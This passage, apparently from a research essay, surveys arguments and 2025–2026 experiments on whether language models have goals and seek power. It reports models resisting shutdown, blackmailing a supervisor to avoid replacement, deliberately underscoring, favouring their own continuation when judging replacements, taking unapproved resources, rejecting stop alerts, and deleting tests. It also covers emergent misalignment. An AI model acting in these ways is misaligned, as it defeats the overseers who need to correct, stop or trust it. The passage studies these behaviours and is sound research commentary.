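Tarsney thinks it is not at all obvious that a sufficiently capable system must be goal-directed. But he expects people to build goal-directed systems, because a system that carries out complex plans on its own can replace human labour. If capability required goal-directedness, people could avoid goal-directed AI only by not building very capable AI. If goal-directedness is instead a design choice, companies could leave it out and governments could restrict it, though the resulting systems would be somewhat less useful.

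Shah argues that capability may not require goals, because a system could know exactly how the world will develop, and how to change it, without using any of this knowledge to decide what to do. Nobody would build such a system on purpose, but that doesn't show that intelligence requires goals. It is harder to say whether a system could be useful for difficult tasks without having goals of its own.

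Shah's example is Google Maps, which plans routes without having the goal of getting anyone to their destination. A critic replies that it only searches a map that people have given it. A system that could plan in unfamiliar situations would have to build its own model of the world, and any good model would include the fact that resources and influence are useful. Yet knowing that something is useful is different from wanting it. A reader can learn many effective ways of seizing power from a good history book without wanting to try any of them.

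The critic also doubts that it helps to have people carry out the system's plans. People who follow a plan they can't understand are in effect part of the machine, the critic argues, and people who can understand it might as well let the system carry it out. The first point is persuasive. A system asked for the most effective plan may propose acquiring a lot of power because that would be effective, and people who followed the plan blindly would be acquiring that power on the system's behalf. On the second point, the critic overlooks that people who check a plan before anyone acts on it can reject it or ask for one that involves less power.

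But a system that acts directly can react faster and handle more decisions than one that waits for approval, so a company that requires approval may lose business to one that doesn't. This is the main reason to expect people to build goal-directed systems even if they don't have to.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design computer chips, and others might help develop new services. The whole collection, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, could do whatever people might ask of a superintelligent agent without containing any single system that pursues long-term goals in the world.

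Suppose a city wants a new bridge. One AI service proposes designs, another looks for weaknesses in them, and a third estimates costs. Officials choose a design, and other services plan the construction. Each service may be far better at its task than any human engineer, but the task ends when the service delivers its result, so it has no reason to resist being switched off afterwards.

Bostrom's paperclip example showed that an agent with a limited goal may still use unlimited resources to make sure it succeeds. Drexler's proposal avoids this difficulty if it limits the work as well as the goal. For example, a service that has an hour and a fixed amount of computing power to check a bridge design reports what it has found when the hour ends. This depends on the limits holding, and a service that could break into other computers might get around them.

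Another difficulty is that bounded parts can form an unbounded whole, as in Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive. A collection of services could become such a whole if people connected them so that each one's output started the next one's task. Drexler is right that a system of services need not behave like a single agent with a utility function, as the company board shows, but a board with inconsistent preferences can still pursue profit quite effectively. The safety of his proposal depends on where people remain in the process and whether they can change its direction.

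Drexler's report remains a good argument against the claim that very capable AI has to be a single agent with goals of its own, but it has done less well as a forecast. Developers have built language agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, because many customers would rather hand over a whole project than manage many separate services. The forecast wasn't entirely wrong, though, since these agents usually work on one assigned task at a time, as the services Drexler described do.

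### Goals stated in words

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and therefore less risky. The language agents they had in mind store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text and use a language model to decide what to do based on them.

This would help with several of the problems Thorstad discusses. The tomato-watering agent with the bucket over its head went wrong because its designers had expressed their wishes as a score. The owner of a language agent can tell it to keep the tomatoes watered, and the model has already learned that wearing a bucket doesn't water them. The agent also doesn't have to infer its goal from a limited set of training examples, as the agent that learned to collect keys did. If it starts planning something strange, people can read the plan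 and change it.

One reply is that the language model has to interpret the words, and its training may have given it tendencies that no one wrote down. An agent told to "make the tests pass" might repair a faulty program or delete the tests, depending on what its training rewarded. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote, they could treat language agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning as alternatives, but the contrast has since become less clear because the models inside many language agents have also been trained extensively with reinforcement learning.

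A readable plan is also useful only if the system follows it. If the written plan omits some of what determines the system's actions, readers will be too confident about what the system will do. Researchers can test whether the system follows its plan by changing the text and checking whether the behaviour changes with it.

Finally, a clearly stated goal can still be harmful. If a user asked an agent to maximise a company's profits for the next fifty years, gaining power would help the agent do so no matter how well it understood the request. A malicious user could also state a malicious goal clearly.

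Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that a goal written in a sentence is easier to correct than one spread across billions of numerical settings. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether that written goal is the only one influencing the system.

### The model, the character and the system

When a language model acts, the goal could belong to the model, to the character it plays, or to the whole system. A model on its own produces text. Developers train it to write as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant, but it can write as many others. Tarsney's description of a language agent adds a user's objective, a plan, and software that carries out the plan and reports the results.

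Suppose someone asks a model to write a negotiation between a buyer and a seller. We can predict the characters' lines by assuming that the buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one, but we can't say that the model favours either. If it has any goal here, it is to write a convincing negotiation. If a programmer then connects the buyer's lines to a real bank account, the buyer's goal affects how real money is spent, even though the model hasn't changed. A character's goals can therefore be dangerous whether or not the model shares them.

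In other cases it makes more sense to ascribe the goal to the whole system. Imagine a language agent whose task is to find a cheap flat. Its objective and notes are in a file, and halfway through the search its owner replaces the model with a newer one. The new model reads the file and continues looking. Because the search continues without the model that began it, the goal seems to belong to the system that includes the file.

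A model might also have goals that it keeps in every role. Suppose training had left it with a tendency to favour its own continued use. Two copies negotiating a rent, one for the tenant and one for the landlord, might oppose each other as instructed, yet both might mislead their users when asked whether to switch to a competitor's model. Someone who read only the two stated objectives would not discover this shared goal.

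The convergence thesis predicts different behaviour depending on whether a goal belongs to the agent, the underlying model or a character the model plays. An agent whose only goal is to find a flat has a reason to protect its file and keep its search going, but no reason to stop its owner from installing a better model. A model with a goal of its own has a reason to prevent its replacement, and perhaps to cooperate with its copies in other systems. A goal that belongs only to a character may be easiest to remove by changing the instructions that produce the character. An experiment in which an agent avoids shutdown is therefore hard to interpret until researchers have varied the objective, the model and the character separately. They could give the same model different objectives and characters, and give different models the same objective, to see when the behaviour persists.

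## Experiments on whether language models have stable goals and values

Suppose someone tells a language model to build the tallest tower it can from a few blocks, and it builds a shorter one than the blocks allow. It may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may have that skill and not use it. Only the second explanation would be evidence of how strongly the model pursues its goal.

### How fully models use their abilities

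Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and score it as follows:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that towers built at random average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and its measuring skill would allow 17 cm. Its score is then (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀) = (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

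To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading contained a random error. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its error. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. In harder tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones.

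The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. All of them measured each block fewer times when estimating its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

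The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and the order did not simply follow skill. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its whole task, but no better than other models when building was part of a larger task. This is some evidence against the claim that models become more goal-directed as they become more capable, but it is weak evidence about current systems, because developers have since put much more effort into training models for long tasks.

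A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. If training has rewarded short answers, the model may stop measuring to keep its answer short. Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly models pursue the goal in the prompt, and they note that people similarly trade off an assigned goal against background goals such as saving energy. A high score is ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned objectives may behave helpfully because doing so is useful to it. The power-seeking argument is mainly about goals that nobody put in the prompt, so researchers need another way to find out what a model values.

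### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such values in the choices models make between possible outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to choose whichever option came first.

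They summarised each model's choices by giving every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. When one set of such numbers accurately predicts a model's choices, a single ranking of outcomes describes its preferences well.

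The numbers predicted the choices of larger models better. For the largest, the chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular fell below 1%. The value that larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible results. These findings fit Grace's expectation that systems will become more coherent as they improve, and they are evidence against the view that language models only repeat unconnected opinions.

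Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models had stronger preferences against outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but their moderate preference for other kinds of power didn't change with size. Larger models also had stronger preferences against futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Omohundro predicted that agents would protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that present models actively resist changes to their preferences.

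The study also bears on the independence reading of the orthogonality thesis, on which we can infer nothing about a system's likely goals from its intelligence. More capable models had more similar preferences, so one could infer something about a model's preferences from its capability. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train large models on overlapping data. If so, a developer who used very different data might produce an equally capable model with different preferences. The similarity also doesn't show that the shared preferences are good.

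### Whether wording produces the preferences

If a model must answer "A" or "B", its answer can't show indifference between them. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they let a model answer that it had no preference.

They also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied only whether the answer options ran from most to least agreement or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an answer. These changes in format often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

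Mazeika and colleagues partly guard against this by presenting each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" correctly appears indifferent. But their method makes it hard to distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. Researchers could look for gaps by adding a dollar to one of two options that a model chooses equally often. If the model still chooses the two equally often, even though it reliably prefers the improved option to the original, it probably has a gap.

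### Whether models act on their preferences

A model could rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about the ones it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models' rankings of outcomes affect how well they work. The study first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The rankings were again coherent, correctly predicting 94.4% of choices that had not been used to fit them.

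The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promises. If the model's preferences motivated it, the entry for the higher-ranked outcome should have won more than half the time.

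Zhou and Ackerman made similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could notice:

| Change to the prompt | How often the entry written with the change won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high instead of low | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
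| A harmful cause instead of no stated cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. A wider gap between outcomes in a model's ranking didn't lead to a bigger difference in the quality of its work, and models did no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't help either.

This undermines a natural reading of *Utility Engineering*, that a coherent ranking is already something like a goal. Mazeika and colleagues offered evidence that models act on their utilities, since the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But a model that names a painting is still stating a preference, and it gives up nothing and does no work to save the painting.

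Defenders of the argument from power-seeking could reply that preferences may influence decisions more than effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The argument concerns decisions at least as much as effort. An AI system that copied itself to another server whenever it could would be worrying even if the prospect never improved its essays. A weaker reply is that the models didn't believe the sponsor's promises. Harmful causes lowered the quality of the work, so the models weren't simply ignoring the promises, though training them not to assist with harm could produce that effect without any belief about what the sponsor would do. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models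 because of the cost, so their result doesn't rule out stronger motives in those systems.

### Steady errors and scattered errors

The argument from power-seeking predicts a particular kind of failure, in which a capable system keeps working towards something its developers didn't want. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' failures look like this. They gave models each question at least 30 times. A model that chooses the same wrong answer every time has high bias, while one that scatters its answers has high variance. With the right measure of error, the two add up:

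error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about topics such as an AI's own survival. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This could simply mean that models answer hard questions less consistently, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts varied more, even though they were about equally accurate.

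Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and perhaps less so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that the share of a system's error due to variance is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is. Suppose a small model has 30 units of error from bias and 10 from variance, while a larger model has 1 from bias and 3 from variance. The share from variance rises from 25% to 75%, although the larger model has less of both kinds of error, so it would be misleading to call it less coherent in the ordinary sense. In the comments, the researchers behind the paper accept that their use of "coherence"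 confused readers and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. They still defend their finding about longer reasoning, and say that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less scattered.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even comparisons between attempts at the same question. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the extra scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single measure covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes, so a trend in the total may not show which of them is growing.

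The most important disagreement is about schemers, systems that behave well while planning to gain power. The authors say that a schemer would consistently achieve an outcome we don't want, and so would show up as bias. RobertM replies that it could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. RobertM has the stronger argument, because a schemer taking a science test would have good reason to answer correctly, and its remaining errors would be ordinary mistakes, as scattered as those of an honest model. Another participant defends the paper more modestly, arguing that if models became good at pursuing goals before they learned the right ones, we would expect them to fail consistently in new situations, so scattered failures are extremely weak evidence against this.

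The experiments also leave out reward misspecification, one of the main reasons to expect bad goals. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets and believe these involved no meaningful misspecification. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. For example, an agent that learned to delete failing tests because this earned rewards would make the same error reliably.

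High variance is not always reassuring either. An agent might do its job in 99 runs out of 100 and in the other carry out a competent plan to seize its company's servers. Most of its error would count as variance because its average behaviour is good, yet it would be highly goal-directed in that one run. Developers may also be able to reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. They point out that an agent usually can't undo its actions in the world and try again. But it could draft several plans and compare them before acting.

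### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write code with security flaws could make it behave badly in areas unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

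If fine-tuning had taught the model only to write flawed code, the two versions should have had the same effect. That they didn't suggests the model also learned something about the kind of character who would write such code. A teacher has a good reason to show students a security flaw, but someone who slips one into a customer's program is probably dishonest in other ways too. On this explanation, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls the persona hypothesis, training strengthens a character the model could already play. Earlier researchers found that the effect can also be benign, with fine-tuning on one set of facts making a model more truthful about unrelated ones.

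Later experiments tested this by intervening on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in these numbers that were common to bad training in four unrelated areas. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without the bad training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. These results are good evidence that the directions help cause the misalignment.

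Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar effects in four models whose parameters are public. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those connected with safety and with being an assistant. Adjusting single features could make well-behaved models misaligned at rates of up to 62%, or return misaligned models nearly to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

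However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that the same fine-tuning changes the answers to some questions much more than others, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning can help predict which. A model that answers some questions like a villain and others like an assistant doesn't clearly have a new final goal, since it may only have become more likely to play a bad character.

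### What the shift in values means for orthogonality

These experiments give some support to the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis. If the same model can behave like a helpful assistant or a villain after a small adjustment, its level of ability doesn't fix its values. This inference requires that the adjustment leave the model's abilities intact, which researchers can check by giving it the same skill tests before and after. Adding directions to a model's activations is especially relevant because it doesn't change the model's parameters or any knowledge stored in them, though it could still interfere with the model's use of that knowledge.

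But villains' goals are a small and familiar part of the range of possible goals. Armstrong already observed that human goals run from those of saints to those of serial killers. The experiments show that models can imitate both, but not that a model could value only paperclips or would keep such a goal as it became more intelligent. A stricter test would be to train a capable model to pursue a goal that hardly any character in its training data has, then check whether it pursues that goal in new situations without becoming less capable.

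The way the values change together is more of a problem for arguments that treat an agent's values as independent draws, as Gallow's model does. If we learn that a language model deliberately sabotages code, we should expect it to lie as well. Training on human text seems to produce groups of traits that resemble human characters, so counting the possible combinations of values is a poor way to predict which ones a model will have. This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, since other training methods might separate the traits.

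It is also unclear whether this should reassure us. If good traits come together, developers may not have to teach each one separately. But bad traits spread in the same way, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more areas made the broad misalignment worse. Thorstad expects broad training on human text to narrow a system's mistakes about its goals. Emergent misalignment is a counterexample to at least part of that expectation, because broad training gave the model a villainous persona that a narrow fault in training could bring out.

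## Experiments on self-preservation and power-seeking in language models

Emergent misalignment shows that a language model can take on the character of a villain, and many machines in fiction resist shutdown. A model that resists shutdown in an experiment may be imitating these machines, or it may have misunderstood its instructions. In either case, its resistance would not be evidence for the convergence thesis, which predicts that it would protect itself as a means to its goal.

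### What a fair test requires

The convergence thesis covers agents with a wide range of final goals, so researchers can't test it with a single goal. Suppose an AI agent avoids shutdown while solving maths problems. To support the thesis, researchers would have to find that it also does this when translating letters or booking flights, and that it does so less when staying on doesn't help with the task. An agent that resists shutdown whether or not this helps is acting from habit, or values survival for its own sake.

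A confused model can look as if it is protecting itself. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 read that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would make it unlearn things instead of deploying it. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. The instructions also said that the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often concluded that they wanted a low score. When the researchers removed this sentence and marked the passage about consequences as not meant for the model, the rate fell to between 4% and 7%, close to what honest mistakes would produce. These changes also made the consequences less prominent, so the comparison doesn't isolate confusion perfectly, but it makes self-preservation a much less likely explanation.

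Researchers can also suggest the behaviour unintentionally. In another test, a model found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, warning that certain reports would lead to retraining and telling it not to mention the note. Because the note tells the model what to do and why, a model that complies may only be following advice.

Researchers often adjust a scenario until some misbehaviour appears, which can also bias their results. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that misbehaviour is rare enough that its first scenarios typically produced none. Suppose a team tries fifty versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, and keeps the version with the most misbehaviour. The rate in that version is probably high partly by luck, so if the team then removes the threat,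 the rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying out their adjustments on randomly chosen versions and models.

### The shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have interrupted their work. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad describes a version of the study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt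 said this instruction took priority over any other.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), both at Google DeepMind, asked in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* whether the models were simply unsure which order to follow, since they could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of a similar test. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything other than proceeding directly with the shutdown as a failure to comply.

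| What the model learned | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until partway through the task | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown might come and that it should comply | 84% |
| In advance, that shutdown took priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown until it had finished the task | 100% |

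OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The final version is the most informative because shutdown no longer conflicted with the task, but a model that strongly valued survival for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist.

Gemini's output also often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge rather than a real shutdown. This happened in 33% of the runs where it had no warning and didn't comply, and in 89% of the smaller number where it was warned and still didn't comply. One reader thought the instructions were clear enough, because if a teacher tells you to let go of your pen when someone comes to take it, you don't hide the pen. One of the researchers prefers to compare the test to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. In the researcher's view, most players would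 assume that the puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

Palisade found in a follow-up that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than theirs, which they consider further evidence that wording matters. One of Palisade's researchers has since said that both sides attribute much of the behaviour to something like a drive to finish tasks rather than a general wish to survive. The researcher also thinks nobody should be satisfied with how little we understand models' motives.

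Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and that no model could have done serious harm. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. This slightly understates the problem with o3 and GPT-5, which resisted in most runs until they were told not to. Developers won't always foresee the need for that instruction.

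### Whether a drive to finish tasks counts as convergence

In the discussion of the reanalysis, one of the researchers distinguishes narrow from general instrumental convergence. A model shows narrow convergence if it resists shutdown because shutting down would interrupt the task in its prompt, and general convergence if training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thinks narrow convergence and obedience to instructions fully explain the results of the shutdown tests.

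A critic replies that the theory never required anything more. If a model receives a different goal in every session and works out each time that it needs to stay on, it will resist shutdown in nearly every session, even though no goal lasts between sessions. The critic is right about the theory, since Omohundro's chess robot also resists being turned off only so that it can play chess.

But the distinction still matters for safety. If a model takes its goals from the prompt, users can tell it that accepting shutdown comes before everything else, and in these tests that worked. The critic expects such instructions to prevent only the behaviour they mention, so a model that accepts shutdown might still report its user to the government. The researcher hopes a general rule would be enough, such as never doing anything the developers would object to if they fully understood it. The shutdown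 tests can't settle this, because the instruction that worked best was specifically about shutdown.

### Blackmail without a task to protect

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails. Thorstad recounts that Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

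A commenter on the reanalysis quotes the study's description of a version without a goal conflict. The model had no explicit goal, and it learned from emails that its replacement had the same priorities and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This is hard to explain as a way to complete an assigned task, because there was none and the replacement would apparently serve the company at least as well. Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others didn't believe that the replacement shared their priorities, and some stated that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected that a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup all contributed.

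This is better evidence of a general tendency than the shutdown tests, but the scenario could easily prompt role-play. A few emails present both a threat and a secret that could avert it, as a thriller would, and a model may continue the story in the obvious way. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Lynch's team had adjusted the scenario to elicit the behaviour, which is a legitimate way to show that a failure can happen but makes the rates hard to interpret.

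*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 65% of runs of the affair scenario, and in 11% when the prompt assigned it the role of a principal. In a version about bribery, combining the roles of principal and mother reduced the rate from 36% to 8%. These results fit the role-play explanation, though a role people associate with responsibility may also act as an indirect instruction to behave well.

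### Judging one's own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests for self-preservation by checking whether a model's advice changes with the role it is given. Each of the 1,000 scenarios compares an AI system already in use with a candidate replacement that scores up to 5 percentage points better on average. A model judges the same scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. The model counts as biased if it recommends keeping the current system when in that role but replacing it when in the candidate's role.

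Across 23 models, the rate of this reversal ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without extended reasoning. The rate exceeded 40% in thirteen models. Models often cited the costs of switching when they were the current system but dismissed those costs when they were the candidate.

The model reverses its advice even though the facts are the same both times, so general caution about upgrades can't explain the reversal. But the model could be arguing for an assigned side, as a school debater does, without caring which side wins. Researchers could test this by asking it to speak for a company that sells one of the two systems. If changing the client affected its advice as much as changing which system it is, the reversal would be advocacy rather than self-preservation.

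Reasoning reduced the bias. Qwen3-8B reversed its advice 85.6% of the time when it answered directly and 41.6% when it reasoned first. If the bias came from models working out that survival is useful, we might expect more reasoning to strengthen it. The opposite result suggests that the bias is a quick response to the assigned role, although a model that reasons for longer may also notice that its argument looks self-serving.

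### How often models take forbidden shortcuts

The rates are much lower in studies that imitate ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a useful shortcut. In one task, an agent short of credits had to keep a cloud service running and could take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts would have kept the agent's own machine running past its planned end. Models took such shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17% of their runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

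Each task had eight versions, which makes the study more informative about causes than the overall rate suggests:

- When the approved procedure could not succeed, the rate rose from about 2% to about 18%.
- When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it about 8% of the time if it was useful and less than 1% of the time if it was not.
- Telling models that success was critical made no difference, and adding a threat to their existence made almost none.

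There is good evidence that some models choose unapproved actions because they work. In most of the cases the researchers confirmed, the model had tried the approved procedure first, and in most it had read the relevant rules. A confused model would have been less likely to do either. When the approved procedure for the cloud service failed, GLM-5.1 took the credits and said that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished.

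The evidence for convergence across goals is weaker. Three of the seven tasks account for about 85% of the cases, and some of the shortcuts have little to do with survival or power. A few models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. The researchers found clear signs of this in only 11 runs, but they can't tell how often a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer, with ten tasks in a row and 2,800 tasks in total. After correcting for errors by the AI judge, they estimated that the models sought power in 0% to 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often started tasks nobody had yet assigned to it and guessed what they required. Azarm and colleagues think some of these cases were mistakes rather than attempts to gain power.

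Before those corrections, the average rate was 2% without any threat and 1% when the prompt said the model would be terminated if it passed too few tests. The threat did lead Claude Opus 4.6 to go back and repair earlier failures when its results were close to the limit, and it openly said it was doing so to stay above it.

The researchers also sent the models an alert partway through their work, telling them to abandon the task and including a code that their original instructions had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%, usually treating them as suspected forgeries. The low rates of power-seeking exclude these rejections, which Azarm and colleagues classify as resistance to changing goals. Suspicion is a reasonable response to an unexpected order, and the alert reached Claude as an ordinary user message. But a rejected alert would be a problem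 for an operator who needs to stop a system quickly, whatever the reason for the rejection.

GPT-5.2's results varied widely with the test. It sought power in about 1.5% of tasks as a system administrator, while the chat version of the same model reversed its advice in 61% of the role-swapping scenarios. Neither figure measures how often it would act to preserve itself in general. Developers have since released more capable models.

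### Changing the incentives

Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI measured what makes models misbehave more or less often, rather than relying on overall rates. They built eleven scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They then varied twelve features independently in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. Six features were strategic, meaning they affected how much the model stood to gain from misbehaving or whether anyone would notice. The other six included the date and the instructions about acting independently.

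UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving the model an explicit goal multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, as did implying that people's aims conflicted with its own. An increase of that size would raise a 10% rate to about 14%. Threatening to replace or restrict the model was not among the features with the largest effects, which counts against the view that self-preservation is the main motive. Telling the model not to do anything people would disapprove of greatly reduced misbehaviour but did not eliminate it, which gives some support to the hope that general instructions can work.

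Strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour. UK AISI cautions that a different selection of features might have given a different split, but it considers the results partial support for the view that models in such scenarios are really misaligned. The study found no overall tendency for strategic features to matter more in more capable models. It did find some evidence that these models are more sensitive to goal conflicts, as a defender of the convergence thesis would expect. But a goal conflict might also affect a model by drawing its attention to the opportunity to misbehave.

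### Whether reinforcement learning makes models more instrumental

Reinforcement learning rewards results, so we might expect it to teach models to seek useful means of achieving them, including power. Yufei He and colleagues built the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to test whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover behaviours such as evading shutdown, running copies of oneself and deception. Another model judges whether each response expresses instrumental reasoning.

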